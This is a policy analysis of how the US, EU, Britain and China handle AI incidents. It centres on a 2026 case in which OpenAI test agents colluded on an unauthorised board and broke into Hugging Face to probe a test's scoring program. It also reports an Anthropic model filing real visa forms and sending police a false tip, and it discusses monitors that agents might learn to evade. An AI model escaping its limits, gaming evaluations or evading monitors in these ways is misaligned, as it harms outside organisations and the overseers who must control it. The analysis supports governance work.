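Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry, and its president later accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. A company with more to hide might have refused to cooperate, and the board could have done little about it. The board's industry members brought expertise but also conflicts of interest. Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair, recused herself from the Microsoft review, and another member acted in her place.

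In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the board's members along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board never finished its investigation into how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. It was a separate investigation body created by executive order, which made it quick to set up and to abolish. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to create a new one.

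### A shrinking lead agency

The annex requires each agency to have enough standing capacity for its role, which CISA has struggled to maintain. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*, CISA's workforce fell from 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 by March 2026. Only about 40% of the remaining staff were working that month because funding for the Department of Homeland Security had lapsed. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress that CISA's ability to respond to new incidents might suffer.

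The administration has since at least partly changed course. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reported in November 2026 that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more. But MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* noted that the president's budget proposal for 2027 would eliminate about 867 CISA positions.

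In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that the cuts at CISA had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Monaco had wanted to settle roughly the same question ten years earlier. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* found organisations turning to consultants and industry alliances. Many of these sources were anonymous, and nobody has measured the effect on incident responses. In August 2026, House Democrats asked the GAO to study the effects of the cuts (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

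CISA had also gone nearly two years without a director confirmed by the Senate. The latest nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, had his hearing on 19 November. The national response plan, which explains how the directive works in practice, is also overdue for revision. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) gave the end of 2024 as the date for replacing the 2016 version. CISA published only a draft for public comment that December and still listed it as a draft in August 2025.

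Coordination at the top has been just as unsettled. In 2021 Congress created the post of national cyber director to advise the president, alongside the National Security Council officials who already handled cyber policy. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) quoted the director, Sean Cairncross, as saying there had been "no single coordinating authority". He lost the job in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would fill it temporarily. Clayton already chaired the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Putting one person in several posts may speed up decisions, but it also means the intelligence side of the response has no separate head to argue its case.

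In August 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making CISA the lead agency for protecting the AI industry, including companies' models and data centres, from cyber attacks. The group chose CISA because it already works across many industries. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, said in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) that formally naming any lead agency for AI security would start a turf war.

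## AI incidents in the United States in 2026

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the best known of a series of accidents in which AI agents left their developers' tests and entered other organisations' systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed such cases. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands more such cases might have happened over the summer.

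No institution in Washington was responsible for handling an AI system that escaped its developer's control. Directive 41 divides the response to a cyber attack among the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies, but its drafters had hackers and foreign states in mind. In July the attacker was software that another American company was testing. In October the White House set up a task force, and three agencies published voluntary guidance. Members of Congress have proposed several new institutions.

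### Who did what at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

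Containment therefore happened in two steps, about a week apart. Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them at the source, and during that week OpenAI did not know it needed to. More destructive agents could have used the time to attack someone else.

Federal officials depended on the companies to tell them what had happened. The law that will require companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA had not taken effect, and it focuses more on victims of attacks than on developers whose systems cause them.

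OpenAI investigated its own agents. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, also examined the incident, and all three published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its purpose seems to have been more to find out how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

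An investigator who saw only Hugging Face's servers would have seen what looked like an ordinary break-in. The explanation was in OpenAI's records of the agents' messages and reasoning, which METR had no legal power to demand. Johnson reported complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood instead of established incident-response firms. The company under investigation would choose its investigator in either case, though an incident-response firm would probably know more about break-ins and less about why an AI agent committed one.

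Hugging Face rebuilt the affected systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, two days after the three reports came out. OpenAI decided when to resume training without needing approval from a public body, whereas the owner of Three Mile Island needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to restart its undamaged reactor.

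Private organisations did all of the publicly visible work, from detection to the decision to resume. Federal agencies may have helped, but there is no official public account of what they did.

### Could any agency have investigated?

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, argued that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the breach. The division of tasks since October helps illustrate what they meant.

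| Institution | Main task in an AI incident | What it lacks as an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department's AI centre, part of NIST | Tests models, writes guidance and receives voluntary reports | Power to compel evidence |
| CISA | Helps victims and receives reports of cyber incidents | Authority over the AI developer |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gives technical advice and receives voluntary reports | A role in investigating American companies |
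| FBI | Investigates possible crimes | A clear mandate where nobody meant to commit one |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and can demand documents | A large staff able to test advanced models |
| States | Receive some reports from developers | Access to national intelligence, and authority outside their borders |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the government's main standards laboratory. Its AI centre comes closest to having the right engineers, but it works with developers by agreement.

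The FBI can obtain a search warrant, but only if it has reason to suspect a crime. Federal law on computer intrusion generally requires somebody to have gained access intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. The Justice Department has since created a task force on AI that includes the FBI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that a memorandum of 13 October set it up to coordinate investigations across the department and keep them from interfering with one another. The task force's stated concern is misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and people committing fraud, which does not obviously cover an agent that acts on its own initiative.

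State law also has gaps. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards also counts, but only in circumstances that suggest a much greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the July breach qualified. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

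Arnold and Llerena's claim therefore holds up well for each agency on its own, but it is weaker for the government as a whole. If someone had rated the incident as significant, officials could have formed a coordination group under Directive 41 and combined the FBI's legal powers with the expertise of NIST and the NSA. The group might well have found the cause, but it would have had no duty to tell the public, and no institution had the job of both finding out what happened and publishing it.

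### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after ordering federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not define a more advanced kind of system.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its three vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The outside participants include Condoleezza Rice, who was President Bush's national security adviser during the planning for the Iraq War. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

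Details of the charter came out before the White House published anything official. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* relays reports by The Wall Street Journal and Politico on a copy of it. The charter covers threats to services such as water, energy, finance and transport. Under the charter, the Force must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government when someone breaks into their systems or bypasses a model's safeguards. Automated alerts are another possibility.

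According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then to deliver its report. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It has to cover the risks of AI, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The President's science advisers will write a separate report on risk for the Force.

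The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have divided its work among themselves. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael would design the system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, would lead a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Clayton took over Cairncross's post in November and so held both of the offices meant to lead the group. The Force also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

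It is less clear what the Force can order anyone to do. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that Trump's announcement did not specify its authority and that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The Force looks most like a coordinating council whose chair is close to the president. The White House Office of Homeland Security also drew influence from closeness to the president after 2001, but such influence can disappear when the president loses interest.

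### Leadership and protection

Trump gave the Force two aims in the same announcement. It would coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World", and it would also "protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans", according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. In the model of a combined agency, the less visible aim suffers when politicians strongly reward the other one. Trump seems to reward the first aim more. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported that he considers outpacing China and preserving the economic gains from AI more important than answering public concerns. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

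Michael's position is the most awkward. His regular job is to keep the American military technologically ahead, and his department has contracts with several of the companies that would report their failures to him. The two roles may sometimes support each other, since a military that relies on an AI system has good reason to find out when it misbehaves. But a company may be less frank with a large customer than with an office that buys nothing, for fear of losing contracts, and Michael may be reluctant to discredit a system that the military needs.

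Ferguson has a milder version of the same conflict. He chairs the FTC, which can sue AI companies, and now also helps lead a body whose first aim is to keep their industry ahead. He has kept all his previous powers.

The administration argues that the government can protect the public without slowing the industry down. Trump says more regulation would hinder the United States in its competition with China. The companies that signed the accord agreed to outside audits and regular meetings on good practice, and supporters say light oversight is the best way to balance safety and speed. If Clayton is right about the danger of coming second, leading in AI is also partly a safety goal. Clayton also points to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, developed risk models with the industry.

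Having the same people consider both aims has some merit. Two separate agencies could each refuse to consider the other's concern, and the president would still have to choose between them. Unlike the old Atomic Energy Commission, the Force also licenses nothing, so it cannot approve an unsafe model to help the industry.

The comparison with finance is less reassuring. The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission work with banks and brokers, but also inspect them and can punish them. Risk models that an industry helps to design can also be badly wrong. Northern Rock, for example, was using its own risk models with its regulator's permission when it ran out of money.

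In its first weeks the Force was willing to criticise a leading company in public. After Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in October, the Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Issuing a warning is easy for an administration, but asking a company to stop an important training run while a Chinese rival was catching up would be harder.

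Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. That is a reasonable worry about any body that a president creates without Congress. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, was set up under an executive order, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The day after the Force first met, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gave the government its first definition of a control incident, the kind of event that had happened at Hugging Face. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside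 the company. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information.

The same event can be both. The table below applies the two definitions to some real and some invented cases.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An agent in a test submits forms on a real government website | Yes | Probably not |
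| An agent makes a payment that its operator never authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them | No | Yes |
| A thief copies a company's model | No | Yes |

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. A rule that covered only hacking might not have applied to this incident.

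The definition is useful for sorting incidents afterwards but would be a poor trigger for an emergency response, because it depends on whether an attacker was directing the agent, which may take weeks to find out. In mid-July, nobody at Hugging Face could have said whether someone had sent the agents. Responders would have to treat such an event as both kinds of incident until they knew more.

The agencies postponed work on a common severity scale like the 0-to-5 scale for cyber incidents. They advise each company to set its own criteria and scores, so two companies could score the same escape differently.

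A second definition covers near-misses, events that did not become control incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies want companies to share these too, because a collection of near-misses can show that the same safeguard keeps almost failing, even if each means little on its own. Companies' voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The NRC's notice about the Davis-Besse plant lacked this kind of detail because it left out what the operators had done.

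MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST may divide the next version of its general guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Companies would then need to know how to handle incidents that belong to both. NIST also plans to clarify who is responsible for what among the developers, deployers and users of a model, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

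### Before an agent runs again

The guidance has ten practices, from preparation to public reporting. Companies should limit what agents can reach, stop them from communicating outside approved channels, and be able to shut them down quickly. Companies should also assume agents will often find weaknesses in the companies' security. The practices on evidence are fairly demanding. A company should keep the model, intermediate versions from its training, and records of its reasoning and of any actions that safeguards blocked.

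The company should also have the important facts checked by people and by AI models from a different family than the model that caused the incident, because closely related models might miss the same thing. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during testing.

Before it lets the agents resume, the company should:

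- rebuild the model and its surrounding software from versions it has verified
- repair the weaknesses that the agent exploited, or report them to whoever can
- test the monitoring, the shutdown mechanism and the limits on network access
- check that the new safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did
- record its decision to resume, including the risks it has accepted, and write a report on the incident.

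Replaying the incident is a good test of the repair, but passing it shows only that the agent could not escape by the same route again. The agencies add that if an incident happens while a model is still learning, recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect. For example, if developers penalised a model only for the escapes that a monitor caught, it might learn to avoid the monitor.

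These steps resemble the British criteria for handing over from response to recovery, except that no other organization takes over. The same company contains the incident, investigates it, repairs the damage to its own systems and decides whether its repairs are good enough. The agencies want outside auditors to take part and senior executives to be satisfied with the risk before work starts again. That at least gives the decision to named people, but they also answer to investors who want the model finished.

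The practices are voluntary, and the agencies expressly say that they are not legal guidance. But lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable care. A company that ignored them would then find it harder to defend itself against a claim by someone its agents had harmed.

NIST's guidance on rogue AI agents does less for their victims than for developers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted about 30 incidents that four AI companies had disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He thought the true total was probably over 80. Nearly all the advice is for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the victims was doing so when the agents reached them.

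His firm sells security services, and the criticism is slightly overstated. The agencies do tell developers to notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised and give them timelines and transcripts. But they set no deadline that applies to all companies, and voluntary notification has been slow. OpenAI informed Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model.

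### Reporting a failure to the people who might punish it

If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the company should notify the hospital, and it may also have a legal duty to report to CISA, the police or California's emergency services office. It could send voluntary reports to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The Force has also told developers to disclose incidents immediately, through a system that Michael was still designing in October. Directive 41 was meant to spare companies this confusion about whom to tell.

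Some of these channels could merge. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so Michael might use the NSA's AI centre instead of building a new office. That would leave fewer channels, but it would also move the reports further from the civilian agencies that help victims.

Making the reports honest will be harder. Hoefer points out that a useful report explains which safeguards failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Plaintiffs and prosecutors would want the same information. The Force plans both a system for candid early warnings and a committee that includes the Justice Department and the FTC. Unless it keeps the two separate, companies will have their lawyers write the reports.

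A company can also report an incident late because it hasn't noticed it. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a crime. Anthropic did not discover this for 72 days, and it told the police in early October. A strict reporting deadline would therefore have saved a few days at most, while better monitoring would have saved more than two months.

American aviation divided responsibility between two agencies, which solved much of the problem of getting people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report theirs to a confidential system at NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, pays for the system but never learns their names. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Accidents and crimes are excluded. Such a system would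 work less well for AI developers, which are so few that a description of an incident would often identify the company, though it might work better for their employees.

### A safety board for AI

The National Transportation Safety Board is the usual model for an investigation body. Congress put it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in the mid-1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. It can compel evidence but cannot make rules or fine anyone. The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days but can reject them. The law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses are less afraid to help.

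A similar board for AI would have filled most of the gap that Arnold and Llerena described. It could have preserved OpenAI's records in July without waiting for an invitation, and it would have had no role in promoting AI or enforcing the accord. Full-time staff and legal powers would have given it an advantage over the Cyber Safety Review Board.

Air accidents are in some ways easier to investigate than AI incidents. They are rare and visible, while AI companies may have had hundreds of escapes in one summer. An AI board would have to choose which escapes to examine, and it would learn of hidden ones only if somebody reported them. Evidence of an AI incident can also disappear faster than wreckage, because a company can change a model or delete its records within minutes. The board would need a rule requiring companies to preserve evidence as soon as they discover an incident.

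Publishing an exact account of how agents escaped might help somebody repeat the attack, or train a later model to do so. The board would probably have to publish the cause and its recommendations and give the technical details only to developers and agencies.

Finding experts may be the largest obstacle, because an AI board would compete for engineers with NIST, the NSA and companies that pay far more. But the transport board has never employed experts on every part of every aircraft. It uses experts from manufacturers and airlines, under its own direction, and excludes those companies' lawyers and insurers from the investigation. An AI board could use OpenAI's engineers in the same way. It would still depend on the company's knowledge, but the company would no longer decide what investigators may ask or publish.

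If prosecutors suspect a deliberate crime, the National Transportation Safety Board gives priority to the FBI. After an AI incident, investigators may not know for some time whether a person deliberately caused an agent's actions, so a similar board for AI incidents would need an agreement with the FBI about evidence before its first case.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed institutions for several of the missing functions, and the proposals divide the work in different places.

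Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has proposed a board to investigate AI incidents. His proposal comes closest to the transport model because it separates finding the cause of an incident from regulating the companies. The board would do little during an emergency. In July, it might have explained the attack sooner and with more authority than METR could, but it could not have stopped the attack.

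A bill from members of both parties would create a single review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 18 November 2026). With a single board, nobody would have to decide whether an event like the July breach was a cyber attack or an AI failure before the investigation began. However, conventional hacking produces a steady supply of large, familiar cases that could crowd out AI incidents, and a board staffed mainly by cybersecurity specialists might treat an AI agent like any other intruder.

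The Frontier Act would create an under secretary with suspension powers. The office would have more authority than either of the boards, and it would let the government act before an investigation was complete. That could have been valuable in August, when OpenAI alone decided how long to pause. But the under secretary would be responsible for both regulation and incident response, and after an accident might have to explain why a system the office had allowed to run was dangerous. An independent investigation board would complement the office, since it could examine the under secretary's decisions as well as the company's.

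Each suspension also needs a clear end, because the official with the power to suspend would have the same reasons for excessive caution that critics see in nuclear regulation. A time limit would reduce this problem, because the official would have to give reasons to renew the suspension.

As its title suggests, the AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutting down AI systems. In the Hugging Face breach, a switch for OpenAI's agents would have been of little use between 13 and 20 July, because nobody knew the agents involved were OpenAI's. A switch would help only if somebody could quickly trace the agents to their owner and no copies were running elsewhere. Shutting down a system can also do harm once hospitals or power companies depend on it, so whoever held the switch would need advice from the people who run those services.

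These proposals could largely coexist. One official could order a suspension, the developer could carry it out, and a separate board could investigate. None of the four is mainly about recovery, so a victim like Hugging Face would still have to repair its own systems and seek compensation in court.

The bills that would impose requirements on companies also face a president who has ruled out federal regulation of AI. He may be more willing to accept a review board that issues no orders. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. The Force's report is due about six weeks later, in time for the new Congress to consider whether to make AI incident reporting compulsory.

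## AI oversight and emergencies in the European Union, Britain and China

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a regulator with the legal power to take an advanced AI model off the market. Britain has a government institute that tests such models but cannot give orders to the companies that make them. China's national emergency plan names AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Each started with a different part of the problem and still has large gaps elsewhere.

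### Who supervises what in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model is the trained core of a product such as ChatGPT and can do many kinds of tasks. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, which may run on another company's model. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most systems. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office also oversees systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

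This arrangement concentrates scarce experts in one office and spares developers from dealing with 27 national regulators. It works less well when a flaw in a model causes harm through a product built on it. If a Spanish company's hiring program discriminates because of a flaw in an American model, the Spanish authority can act against the program, but it needs the Commission to make the developer repair the model.

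The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable of causing large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these developers must address dangers including loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical and biological weapons. They must also report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require changes, and restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

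A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to. Even so, the panel has an official way to raise its warnings, unlike the inspector who worried about the Davis-Besse incident.

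### Following one incident through the system

Suppose an AI agent already on sale in Europe breaks into a Portuguese electricity company's computers and damages equipment so badly that a city loses power for weeks.

The electricity company would probably report first. Under EU cybersecurity law, it must send an early warning to the national cyber authority or response team within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The developer must inform the AI Office, and where appropriate the national authorities, "without undue delay". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.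 The code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

The developer's deadline starts when it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took about a week to conclude this after its agents entered Hugging Face. The Portuguese cyber team could therefore spend days fighting what looks like a human attacker while the AI Office knows nothing. Somebody would then have to realise that the two reports describe the same event.

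In the first hours, the electricity company could disconnect its network, and the developer could shut down the agents if it knew they were its own. The Commission could later restrict or recall the model, but it would normally ask for information and test the model first, a procedure better suited to a dangerous product than to an attack in progress.

The national cyber team would help the company remove the intruder. If the attack spread across borders, EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber crisis authorities, would coordinate, with support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Civil protection services would deal with the effects of the power cut, such as hospitals without electricity. If Portugal could not cope, it could ask the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre to arrange generators and teams from other countries. These bodies can all start work without knowing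 whether AI caused the power cut, but none of them can order an AI developer to do anything.

Portugal and the electricity company would be responsible for the recovery. The EU's Solidarity Fund, which helps member states pay for rebuilding, covers natural disasters and health emergencies but not damage caused by an AI agent.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Commission about their July incidents before the public heard of them, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

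In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Another asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the requests' title, "Simple request for information", misleading. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says, citing a Euronews report, that the Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient.

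On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still did not know how many there had been or which had affected Europe, and had learned of some from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen also says the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, a problem that a duty to report cannot solve, however large the fine.

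By late November the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. An open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged it to use its other powers as well, including testing, fines and removal from the market. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complains that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission is building its own secure test facilities, which should eventually help, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The slow start does not prove that the Office is timid, because four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case that will survive in court.

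The law may also be narrower than the Commission would like. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission's guidelines support a wider reading, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. If the narrower reading prevails, the EU could not fine a company for dangerous experiments it runs before putting a model on the market.

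The Office also has a conflicting mandate because it both supports European AI businesses and polices developers. In November its staff briefed an advisory forum on both kinds of work, according to Uuk. The old Atomic Energy Commission also combined promotion with regulation, but it promoted the same companies it regulated. The most advanced AI models come from American and Chinese developers, so strict enforcement would burden European developers relatively little. The European Commission is more likely to hesitate because European businesses want access to American models and the US government might retaliate.

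### Britain's separate tester

Britain gives testing, cyber response and regulation to different organisations. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, often before release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) describes the institute's purpose as building scientific evidence for policymakers. The National Cyber Security Centre is the technical authority on cyber security and helps organisations respond to serious attacks. At least 13 existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as data protection and broadcasting.

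These regulators mostly act once an AI product is in use. The data protection, communications and equality regulators cannot approve or refuse one in advance, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The equality regulator's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said amounted to a 35% cut.

The argument for keeping the Institute separate from the regulators is that developers will share more with it. They let it examine unreleased models voluntarily, and they are more likely to show an unfinished model to testers who cannot fine them. Their engineers can also discuss a failure without lawyers present. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots works on the same principle.

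Separation also makes it easier for the Institute to admit its own mistakes. In July 2026 it reported that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people on 19 occasions across ten test runs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites this report alongside the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Institute had also been the regulator, it would have had to decide whether its own tests had broken the rules.

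The Institute can discover that a model is dangerous but cannot delay its release. No regulator has to respond to its findings, whereas the American Secretary of Transportation must respond to those of the National Transportation Safety Board.

Voluntary access can also disappear. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. The Institute said Anthropic had told it that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the Institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was confident that access would continue, but admitted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on anything being permanent.

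A legal right to test models might not have helped in September, because no British law could make an American company defy its own government. The power to keep untested models off the British market would have given ministers something to bargain with, though British users might have had to wait for new models.

Britain could keep the Institute separate and still increase the influence of its findings by requiring a regulator to respond to them in public. That regulator would need authority over developers, which no British regulator clearly has now.

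### The call for a single regulator

On 14 September 2026 Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee criticises existing law for regulating the users of AI more than its designers. The regulator would oversee developers, set codes of practice and impose penalties, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. High-risk systems might also need approval before release.

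The existing regulators told the committee in February that they would prefer a body to coordinate them. Four of them have worked together since 2020 in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They argued that because AI has so many uses, each use is best handled by a regulator that already knows the field. The regulators had an interest in keeping their powers, but their argument is reasonable. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, replied that medicines also raise privacy and human rights issues, yet no developed country would do without a medicines regulator.

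The two positions are compatible. A new body could regulate the developers of advanced models while existing regulators deal with how people use them, roughly as in the EU. If the new body absorbed the AI Security Institute, it would gain expert staff, but developers would probably be less candid with them. The committee was studying human rights, so its plan deals more with discrimination, privacy and redress than with containing an escaped AI agent.

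The government's October plans deal with that problem more directly. Narayan announced that a government department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute would work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to change a cyber security bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses, and these are properly reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Later that month the government promised the Institute another £120 million.

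In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, complains that the October speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims, in which case Britain would learn about the break-in but perhaps not about the failed test that caused it.

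Containment plans must also cover emergencies in which no AI system has escaped. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that they were racing to protect themselves from hackers. Withdrawing the models would not have repaired the websites. Software developers and cyber security teams have to do that, and an institute that tests models can do little more than advise them.

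### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the dangers that need public monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and threats to data. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) claims that no other country has a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. This overstates China's preparation, because listing AI security as a danger does not establish who would be in charge.

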